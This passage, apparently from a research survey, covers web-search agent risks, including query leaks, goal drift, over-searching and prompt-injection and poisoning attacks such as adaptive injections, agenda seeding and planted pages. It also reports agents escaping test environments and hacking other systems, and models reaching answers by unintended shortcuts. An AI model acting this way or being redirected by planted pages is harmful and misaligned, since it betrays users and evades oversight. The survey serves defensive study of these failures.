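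| Approval from the user | Purchases or emails that the user would reject | The agent may fail to ask, or the user may approve without reading |

OpenAI's 2025 deep research system had the second limit, because OpenAI ran the model's Python code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. WebGPT could take at most 100 actions per run, but the Wikipedia trick would need only a few if the model could edit pages.

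Approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to recognise, such as a purchase. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent almost always asked before a financial transaction, but it asked less reliably before less important actions. Approving every search would be impractical, since a deep research system may run hundreds for one report.

OpenAI therefore asks users only about suspicious requests. OpenAI says that by March 2026 it had applied its check to searches as well as page visits in deep research. If the system detects that a request would send information from the conversation to an outside party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another approach.

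This check addresses the kind of leak that Gurung and colleagues measured, but the mosaic effect makes such leaks hard to detect. A system that examines each query separately could easily let through the search for 15%, because that figure reveals something only when combined with the earlier searches. To catch it, the system would have to examine the whole series of queries together, as the penalty in *MosaicLeaks* does.

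### Turning off live access

OpenAI also offers a much stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which only lets ChatGPT read stored copies of web pages. No live browsing requests leave the company's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, so websites have no such requests to record. The mode also switches off deep research and agent mode, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports.

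This setting is designed to prevent data leaks, but it doesn't make what the model reads more reliable. OpenAI warns in *Lockdown Mode* that a stored page or an uploaded file can still contain a prompt injection that changes the answer or makes it less accurate.

Lockdown Mode also illustrates Hilton's point about tradeoffs, because strong protection against leaks means giving up deep research, the product that depends most on a search loop. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. For a user with valuable secrets, the protection may be worth losing deep research, which is closer to Habryka's view that good protection requires sacrifices and is sometimes necessary.

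### Agents that left their test environments

Reuters reported that by December 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those agents could do more than search, so the incidents are weak evidence about what a model could do by only sending queries and opening pages. They are stronger evidence that developers can misjudge how well they have contained a more capable agent.

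OpenAI's incident also bears on the older argument about safety during training. The agent attacked systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded from OpenAI's timeline that it did so while OpenAI was training a new model, not testing a finished one. He suspects that the timing is the key to what went wrong. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues had asked for stronger proof of safety "even at train time", when a model is still learning which actions earn a reward.

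## Does the loop keep to the question it was given?

Search agents mostly stay on task when the question is short and factual, but they often search longer than they need to. Staying on task is harder when they write long reports. In an analysis by Yu and colleagues, one research system's reports strayed from the user's request in 51 of 100 cases.

An agent can depart from what the user wanted in three ways. In the case of the Carrow Head lighthouse, they would look like this:

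- **Wandering to another question.** After identifying the engineer, Edwin Marsh, the agent researches his other bridges and answers with a summary of his career.
- **Not stopping.** The agent finds that the bridge opened in 1879 and then searches ten more times.
- **Taking an unintended route.** The user asked the agent to work out the year from the county's records, and it copies the year from a tourist website.

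A grader who sees only the answer "1879" can't tell whether the agent searched too long or ignored the records.

### Why length matters

Small risks of straying add up over a long run, just as small risks of error do. If each step stays on task with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps all do so is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The agent would need about a 99.9% chance of staying on task at each step to have a 90% chance of getting through 100 steps without straying.

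Real runs don't follow this formula, partly because one mistake often causes the next. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that gave clues to a state and asked for its bird. The answer was Idaho's mountain bluebird. One clue mentioned a border with a region of a neighbouring country, and the open model GLM 5.1 took this to mean the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, made the other clues fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Another model, Kimi K2.6, checked candidate states one after another and found Idaho with almost the same number of searches.

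When mistakes cluster like this, more runs can be free of them. In the extreme case, 1% of runs are off task at every step and the rest never are. An average of 99% of steps are still on task, but 99% of runs now stay on task throughout, rather than 37%.

Agents can also recover. Suppose an agent that is on task has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step, and one that has strayed has a 10% chance of returning. After 100 steps, it is on task with probability

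$$\frac{0.10}{0.01 + 0.10} \approx 0.91$$

However, some runs never recover. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, discusses a 2025 test in which models ran a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens per run. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and the models rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the context was.

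### What goes wrong in real runs

Yu and colleagues examined the full trajectories of search agents and deep research systems. For the search agents, they ran GPT-5-mini and the open model MiroThinker-30B in the same harness on 403 questions from BrowseComp, a Chinese version of it, the text-only part of GAIA, and XBench-DS, a set of Chinese questions that need several searches. GPT-5 then classified the errors, using categories the researchers had developed by reading a sample of trajectories. The table adds up the results for the four sets, and a run can count under more than one type of error.

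| | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No error found | 198 | 113 |
| Vague or badly aimed queries | 79 | 67 |
| Ignored evidence it had retrieved | 50 | 6 |
| Relied on extracts without opening pages | 34 | 38 |
| Followed irrelevant pages for several steps | 26 | 5 |
| Stopped too early | 18 | 174 |

Following irrelevant pages, the error closest to wandering from the question, was fairly rare, at about 6% of runs for MiroThinker and 1% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's main fault was stopping too early, which it did in 43% of its runs.

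An error during a run doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. On XBench-DS, GPT-5 found errors in 81 of GPT-5-mini's 100 runs, yet 41 of the 100 answers were correct. Yu and colleagues also counted technical mistakes, such as typing a web address into the search tool instead of opening the page. On GAIA, only 28% of MiroThinker's steps were free of these mistakes, but it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, 75% of its steps were free of them, but it answered only 17% correctly. This is good evidence that agents often recover from small mistakes, and that the number of mistakes is a poor guide to how hard a question is.

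Yu and colleagues also tested two deep research systems on 100 report-writing tasks. Open-deep-research used GPT-5, and step-deep-research used the model Step-3.5-Flash.

| Reports with this error | Open-deep-research | Step-deep-research |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 44 | 13 |
| Goal drift | 51 | 7 |
| Claims that the sources don't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |

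Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Yu and colleagues applied the term broadly, and their count includes reports that missed a key constraint or a formatting requirement. They think the original request influences the model's writing less as the context fills with retrieved text, but they didn't test this explanation.

The two systems used different models and harnesses, so the comparison can't show which caused the drift. GPT-5 also judged the reports, and it had written those of only one system. Despite its drift, open-deep-research scored higher on overall report quality, 0.54 compared with 0.48, so many of its departures from the request may have been small.

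### Searching after the answer is available

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested whether *Search-R1* could already have answered correctly each time it decided to search. This was true of 143 of its 523 searches, or 27.3%. In 60 of the 200 questions, the extra searches only added work. In another 10, the agent could have answered correctly early on, but it searched further and gave a wrong answer.

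Stopping at the best point for each question would have raised the score from 46.5% to 51.5%, but finding that point required knowing the correct answers. A fixed limit on searches was much less effective because some questions need more searches than others. A limit of two lowered the score to 43.0%, and a limit of four raised it only to 47.0%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured the same problem in longer runs. They gave six open models the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, for which people have marked the documents that contain useful evidence. Depending on the model, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches led to no new evidence. After an agent had found its first document containing the answer, 57.9% to 74.0% of later searches added nothing new. These figures probably overstate the waste, because a search that rules out a wrong candidate, such as the other Edwin Marsh, counts as adding nothing.

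More searching didn't go with better results. GLM 5.1 scored highest, at 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest, at 38.0%, with a median of 33. Each model's wrong runs were also 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as its correct ones.

But the length of a wrong run is often a result of the failure rather than its cause. In 48% to 64% of the wrong runs, the agent never retrieved a document with the answer, so it had good reason to keep looking. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of each model's accuracy. The limit would save money, but an agent that can't find the evidence would still need better queries.

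### Questions that no search can answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions are about the future, rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state).

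Across nine models, a search tool raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of responses that correctly withheld a direct answer to the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because people mostly write about what they know, not about what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. When every document a model retrieved contained such a sign, the model correctly withheld a direct answer at least about 90% of the time.

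To measure the cost, Xie and colleagues defined tokens per correctness:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads and $s_q$ the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. A run that writes 1,000 tokens, reads 8,000 and makes four searches has a weighted total of $1{,}000 + 2{,}000 + 2{,}000 = 5{,}000$. If half of such runs answer correctly, the TPC is 10,000.

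OpenAI's o4-mini stopped improving on answerable questions after about seven searches, while its TPC kept rising. The deep research version of o4-mini had a TPC of about 38,900, compared with 176 for GPT-4o-mini without search. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising when to stop. Telling the models that they could decline to answer raised correct abstentions from 50.2% to 60.2% in six of them and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

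### Why agents don't stop

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* that agents notice when their search results are useless but rarely act on it. The researchers gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that sometimes, without warning, returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. After each result, they asked the agent in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful.

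All seven agents rated the results of a failing tool as useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It answered only one of them on its own, but got 114 right when the software forced it to answer.

Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped, but not why. When the prompt stated a limit of eight actions, the smaller models mostly waited until the last action to answer. With a limit of 16, they waited until the sixteenth and made about twice as many tool calls on a failing source, without becoming more accurate. Adding a stopping rule to the prompt only partly worked.

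It worked better when the harness enforced the rule by making the agent answer after it had called five results in a row useless. Every model then got more questions right when the tool was failing. Claude Haiku 4.5's average score across six conditions, including a working tool and tools that recovered, rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that responded to the evidence even partly without this help.

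The benefit of stopping probably depends on the questions. Models can answer many HotpotQA questions from training alone, so a forced answer has a good chance of being right. On an obscure question, it would more often be a guess.

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) proposes stopping the search once the evidence supports every claim the answer needs. For the lighthouse question, those claims would be that Marsh designed the lighthouse, that he designed the bridge at Sele, and that the bridge opened in 1879. On three sets of multi-step questions, this reduced unnecessary searches and mostly preserved accuracy. But the method needs a list of the expected claims, which is harder to write for an open-ended report than for a factual question.

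### Experiments on goal drift

The most detailed experiments on goal drift involve trading stocks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment portfolio over more than 100,000 tokens. An agent's instructions gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pressured it to pursue profit instead, without directly telling it to change its goal. In some tests, the agent also had to pursue the other goal for a while before returning to its main one.

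All four models, from 2024, drifted to some degree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the hardest test, keeping almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Telling the agent in the prompt that the assigned goal was its only goal significantly reduced drift under pressure in every model.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that a model tends to continue the pattern of behaviour already in its context. Arike and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because most of the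 correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that fit the competing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the whole budget. If an agent has 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones, its drift is $0.5 - 0.5 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.3$. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift.

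The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure. Menon and colleagues then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The instructions still stated the original goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble following it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal.

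In a harder test, the models took over after GPT-4o-mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others typically invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. GPT-5.1 was also the only model that resisted inherited drift in all the settings.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the models recovered well on this task after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Many people would consider the assigned goal wrong, so a low drift score isn't always a sign of good behaviour. A model can also hold on to an old goal for too long. When Menon and colleagues changed the instructions partway through a run, Qwen3-235B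 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the previous goal.

### What this means for notes from sub-agents

Neither goal drift study used web search, and the agents always had a choice between two clear goals. The drift scores therefore don't predict how often a search agent will stray from a question. In the closest evidence from search, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain from answering an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones. This also fits the idea that models continue the pattern in their context.

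Inherited drift is a plausible risk for search loops because they often pass work from one context to another, as notes from a sub-agent or a summary of earlier steps. But a summary shows less of the earlier agent's behaviour than a full run does, so the next model may be less likely to imitate it.

But a summary can also hide a mistake. Suppose a planner asks a sub-agent when the bridge at Sele opened, and the sub-agent reports, "Marsh's bridge dates from 1878." That is the year the builders finished it, not the year it opened. The planner can't tell that the sub-agent answered a slightly different question without checking the source. *The Horizon Gap* warns that compressing a context can silently erase parts of it, and the lost part could be a condition the user set.

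One precaution is to give every sub-agent the user's exact question, as *MindSearch* did. This may not be enough, since the models that inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift also had the correct goal in their instructions. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the context closely when several agents work on a long task. In a search loop, the harness could compare each note with the original question before passing it on. Nobody has yet shown how well this would work against inherited drift in search.

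### Reaching the answer by an unintended route

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after finding that the model had reached a few of its answers in unintended ways.

Such shortcuts differ from goal drift because the agent does answer the question. An outcome reward doesn't discourage them, and users often don't say how they expect the agent to find the answer. Someone who asks for a company's revenue may assume that the figure will come from its accounts. If the source matters, the user can name it in the request, but the final answer may not show whether the agent used it.

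### Can people see drift in the trajectory?

A reviewer who reads the full trajectory can often find where a run went wrong, but this is harder while the run is still going. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift builds up gradually through actions that each seem reasonable. For example, looking up Marsh's other bridges could be the start of a detour or a sensible way to check that the agent has the right Marsh.

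Checking each step also takes a lot of reading. MiroThinker took 4,666 steps on just 100 BrowseComp questions, and Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors. A model judge makes checking this many steps practical, but it can make mistakes too.

Asking an agent to state its goal can help show whether it has drifted. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run what goal it was pursuing. In the hardest test, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that didn't match its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These results closely matched how much each agent had drifted.

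But an agent can also state the right goal and not follow it, as some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested did. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested called their results useless and kept searching. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning could miss both problems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) also reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the written reasoning a less complete record.

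The harness can record queries and page requests even when the model writes no reasoning, so a reviewer can compare them with the user's question. This comparison can reveal repeated searches or a change of subject. It is less useful for finding a misread clue, because every later query may fit the agent's misreading of the question.

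## Can the pages a model reads steer the loop?

A page can change a search agent's answer. It can also change what the agent searches for next, because the agent bases its next query on what it has read. Hidden instructions with fixed wording rarely work on recent models. Attackers succeed much more often when they can rewrite an instruction after each failure, or when they plant false facts or new criteria instead of instructions. Nearly all the evidence comes from test environments, so it is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

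### How one page can redirect later searches

A bad page can spoil the answer in both one-off retrieval and a loop, but only in a loop can it also affect which other pages the model receives.

Suppose someone publishes a page that falsely names a Thomas Hale as the engineer of the Carrow Head lighthouse. An agent that believes it will search for Hale's bridges next, and its answer will be wrong even if every later page it reads is accurate. If the same person also published a page about a bridge by Hale, the agent may well find it, even though a search for the original question would not have. Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker's later pages don't have to be relevant to the user's question, as long as one of the agent's own queries leads to them.

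Some deep research systems are exposed even earlier, because they search before they plan. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, describe a system that first retrieves documents $\mathcal{D}^{(0)}$ for the user's question $q$ and then has a planning model $\mathcal{L}$ write a list of subtasks:

$$\mathcal{T} = \mathcal{L}(q,\ \mathcal{D}^{(0)})$$

If an attacker's page ranks high in $\mathcal{D}^{(0)}$, one of the subtasks may take up its subject. The search for that subtask is then more likely to return the attacker's other pages, and their claims end up in the report even if every other subtask is sound.

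An attacker can plant three kinds of content:

| Content | Example | What has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (prompt injection) | Text that people can't see, ordering AI systems to give a certain answer | The model obeys a page |
| False content | A wrong name for the lighthouse's engineer | The model believes a page |
| New criteria | A buying guide that promotes an invented measure of quality | The model lets a page decide what matters |

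A filter that looks for instructions might catch a prompt injection, but it would miss a false name or an invented measure because neither contains an instruction.

### Instructions in fixed wording

Before releasing deep research in February 2025, OpenAI tested it against injected instructions with five goals, such as making it recommend a website or translate something the user hadn't asked about, and made about 200 attempts for each goal. Text attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4.0% of attempts before OpenAI added its protections and in at most 0.51% (one of 197) afterwards. Attacks involving images succeeded in 5.4% to 18.5% of attempts before the protections and in at most 2.6% afterwards.

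Samples of this size can't rule out a small risk. If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about $3/n$. This limit is about 1.5% for 197 failed text attacks and 9% for 32 failed image attacks. OpenAI also expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on 1,024 tasks involving pages that contained injections. Most of the injections came from real websites, where a browser agent in public use had encountered them between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept each injection unchanged but rewrote the page around it to protect people's privacy. The injections worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the model.

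### Instructions that the attacker keeps rewriting

Chen and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection, using feedback from the agent's run. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task, including the original injection, and needed only one to succeed.

| Agent | Original injection | Adapted: attacks on the answer | Adapted: attacks that need an action | Adapted: all attacks |
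|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Some of the adapted attacks only had to change the agent's answer, while others had to make the agent change something, such as a file or a message.

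The low figure, for original injections, is the chance that an existing text not written for this agent works the first time, while the high figure, for adapted injections, is the share of tasks on which a persistent attacker eventually finds a text that works. Repetition alone accounts for some of the difference. If each of 64 independent attempts had the original injection's chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 32% of tasks for Kimi K2. The actual figure was 95%, so rewriting must have made the attacks much stronger. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, but the attacker reached only 31%. This model apparently kept resisting on most tasks, however often the attacker tried.

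Real attackers probably fall between the two figures. Anyone can run a commercial agent on their own pages and revise the pages until the attack works, but they usually don't know what another user will ask. The automated attacker faced the same task throughout, and the agent always received the attacked page. On the open web, the page would first have to appear in the search results.

For a search agent, the attacks that matter most are those that try to change its answer, and every model resisted these less well than attacks that needed an action. Limiting an agent to reading therefore prevents many of the attacks that need an action, but leaves it exposed to the ones models resist worst. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) also found that frontier models remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

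### How common are injections on the web?

In April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that they had searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across 285 of 24.8 million sites. They searched for known phrases and their variants, then checked the matches, so they would have missed injections with unusual wording.

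Many of the injections weren't aimed at users. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other sources, for a total of about 15,400 injections. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, in up to 8% of responses. When the format kept the page's structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

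An agent doesn't read pages at random, so it could encounter injected pages at a higher rate, especially on subjects where money is at stake. *BrowseSafe++* started with 58,036 pages from a single product that AI judges had classified as injected. Filters had already marked all the pages in that pool as suspicious, so the count doesn't give a rate either.

Unreliable pages that contain no instructions are far more common. *SafeSearch: Automated Red-Teaming of LLM-Based Search Agents* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that 4.3% of a sample of 8,933 top search results came from content farms or similar sites. It also describes a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page on GitHub.

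### One unreliable page among real results

Dong and colleagues' *SafeSearch* (unrelated to the training method of the same name) tests what an agent does with one such page. Each of its 300 cases pairs a harmless question with an AI-written page designed to cause one of five harms: misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful advice or obeying an injection. The software adds the page to the end of the real results, in the first search only. Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in up to three harnesses.

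The highest success rate, 90.5%, was for GPT-4.1-mini, but not in a loop. The software searched once with the user's exact words and gave the results to the model. When the same model could search further, it did better:

| GPT-4.1-mini | Injection | Misinformation | All five harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed search | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Up to three searches, as the model chose | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
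| Deep research harness | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

In the deep research harness, most of the injections failed, but more than three-quarters of the misinformation got through. A model can reject an injected instruction because instructions don't belong in search results, but it needs contrary evidence to reject a false claim, and there may be very little on a recent or obscure subject.

Much of the improvement came from extra searches, which dilute the bad page with others. The attack's success rate against GPT-4.1-mini fell from 74.3% when the model could stop earlier to 36.7% when the software made it search nine times, without the deep research harness. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 4.6% when it chose its own searches.

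Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already worked on a small model, Qwen3-8B, which makes attacks look easier. However, the bad page never came back after the first search, which has the opposite effect. In Breadcrumbing, a study described by Luo and colleagues, the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search and make the entries support each other. Attacks then succeeded significantly more often, so dilution only helps if most later results are clean.

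### Do later pages have less influence?

One small study suggests that an injection works less well if the agent encounters it later. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, such as reading a calendar or a file, and put an injection in the result of one of the first five tool calls. The injection succeeded in 60% of runs when it was in the first result, 20% when it was in the second, 10% when it was in the third, and none when it was in the fourth or fifth.

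Most of this drop occurred because the agent finished before it reached the injection. Every task needed only three tool calls, and in 13 of the 20 runs with the injection in the second result, the agent never reached that result. Among runs that did reach the injection, GPT-4o-mini obeyed it in 12 of 18 when it was in the first result, 4 of 7 when it was in the second and 2 of 7 when it was in the third. These numbers are too small to show whether the model was less likely to obey later injections. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed an injection, partly because it made fewer tool calls.

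The result is therefore weak evidence that long searches are safer. A deep research run with a hundred searches would reach many of the later pages that a run ending after three would miss. A longer run also leaves more steps for an early page to influence.

### Pages that support each other

An agent that cross-checks its sources is harder to fool with one page, but an attacker can publish several. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) compared planted pages at increasing levels of sophistication, with the same number of pages at each level so that quantity couldn't explain any difference. According to Luo and colleagues, the ten agents tested became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the planted pages confirmed one another. Prompts that encouraged checking made the agents check more, but the agents rarely corrected a claim they had already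 accepted.

*FORGE* measured how much of a report such pages can take over. Pan and colleagues wrote five pages for each of 25 questions, with each page supplying one step of an argument for a false or slanted conclusion. The pages competed with real web results for a place in the context. A model then extracted 30 claims from each report and compared them with the planted pages. The score is

$$\text{PRISM} = \frac{\sum_c w_c x_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

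where $x_c$ is 1 if claim $c$ matches a planted claim and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_c$ runs from 4 for a simple fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole subject. If a report has ten factual and five framing claims, and two of each match, the score is $(2 \times 4 + 2 \times 8)/80 = 30\%$.

With five planted pages, the average score was 26.4%. Reports that forecast trends did worst, at 35.1%, and reports that compared methods did best, at 14.2%. Further rounds of research didn't steadily raise the score, but the planted material appeared less often as an obvious slant and more often as a plain fact, which a reader would probably find harder to notice.

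The test made the attack easier by adding the planted pages as candidates in every search. On the real web, an attacker would first have to get them into the search engine's results. One way around this is to edit a page that already ranks well. Luo and colleagues describe an attack called WARP that changed about 13 words on a page with user-written content. In simulations, open-source research systems retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports.

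### Changing what the agent compares

Luo and colleagues tested a less obvious attack, which they call agenda seeding. The attacker invents a criterion on which a product does well, without giving the agent instructions or claiming that the product is the best.

The researchers chose 20 kinds of consumer product, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums, and invented five products of each kind. They scored each product on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three of the criteria, so it was the right recommendation, and the attacker's product ranked third overall. An AI model wrote 18 ordinary web pages for each kind of product, including reviews, forum threads and news articles. In a second version, only six of those pages were available, as might happen with a less popular subject.

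The agent searched in three rounds and then wrote a short report with a ranking. It ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3. Each attack used three pages:

- **Promotion:** all three pages claimed that the attacker's product was the best.
- **Promotion with an injection:** the same pages also contained an instruction to AI systems.
- **Agenda seeding:** a buying guide agreed with the other reviews but said that buyers often overlook an invented measure, without mentioning the attacker's product. The other two pages were about the measure and reported that the product led on it.

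The whole experiment, including tests of defences, took 3,520 runs. The table shows how often the agent recommended each product when it had no defence.

| | Attacker's product, 18 pages | Right product, 18 pages | Attacker's product, 6 pages | Right product, 6 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| Promotion with an injection | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
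| Agenda seeding | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in nearly all reports, but most of the other pages contradicted them. No other page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it, and at least 96% of reports included it. The agent searched for the measure by name in 72% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 88% of runs with six.

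Models differed in how much weight they gave the invented measure. With six ordinary pages, Qwen recommended the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs, Kimi in 30% and DeepSeek in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the measure in every report but seldom based its ranking on it. All three models resisted ordinary promotion about equally well, so noticing an advertisement and judging whether a criterion matters seem to be separate skills.

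The attack succeeded more often when the agent searched repeatedly, but it didn't require the loop. With 18 ordinary pages, Qwen and DeepSeek recommended the attacker's product in 12.5% of their combined runs after three rounds of searching and 6.2% after one, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent's general queries often found the attacker's pages about the measure in the first round.

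The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but the percentages don't apply to real products. Three planted pages made up a seventh of the material on a product in the larger collection and a third in the smaller one, far more than an attacker could expect for a popular product. The models ran without extended reasoning, and they couldn't use prior knowledge because the products didn't exist. Luo and colleagues also reviewed 34 earlier studies of attacks and defences and found none that had tested planted pages from start to finish on a commercial deep research product.

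### Which defences worked?

Luo and colleagues tried four defences against agenda seeding. These results combine Qwen and DeepSeek in both collections.

| Defence | Attacker's product, under attack | Right product, under attack | Right product, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
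| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

**Injection detection** has a model check each page for commands aimed at AI systems. It removed every page with an injection and no harmless ones, but it missed all the agenda-seeding pages because they contained no commands. It also increased tokens per run by about 69%.

**Query anchoring** discards follow-up queries whose meaning is too far from the user's question. It made the agent less likely to search for the invented measure but left its recommendations almost unchanged. The filter removed only 39% of queries about the measure, because a query about a supposed quality of power stations isn't far from a question about which one to buy. It also removed 9% of normal queries.

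*FORGE* had reported better results from a defence of the same name. On ten questions, the defence lowered the PRISM score from 38.5% to 18.3% and made the reports more useful. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tests used different attacks and the defences worked differently. Pan and colleagues put the user's question back into the prompt whenever the system planned its next searches, while Luo and colleagues filtered queries after the agent had written them.

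The verification prompt told the agent to cross-check its sources and distrust measures that only a few of them reported. It more than halved the attack's success rate, but mostly by making the agent more reluctant to recommend anything. Under attack, the agent gave no recommendation in 22.5% of runs, and it chose the right product less often than without the prompt.

**Provenance tagging** is Luo and colleagues' own proposal. If a query depends on a named concept that only one site has mentioned, the harness labels the pages found through that query as having a single origin, and the agent must not treat them as decisive. This did no harm when there was no attack, but it blocked only eight of the 32 attacks that succeeded without it. When the attacker mentioned the invented measure on a second site, the defence had almost no effect, and attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with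 18.8% without it.

Detection is also less reliable outside this experiment. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate general-purpose model at detecting injections in text, but it flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages, which a research run would lose. A small model that Chen and colleagues trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of clean pages.

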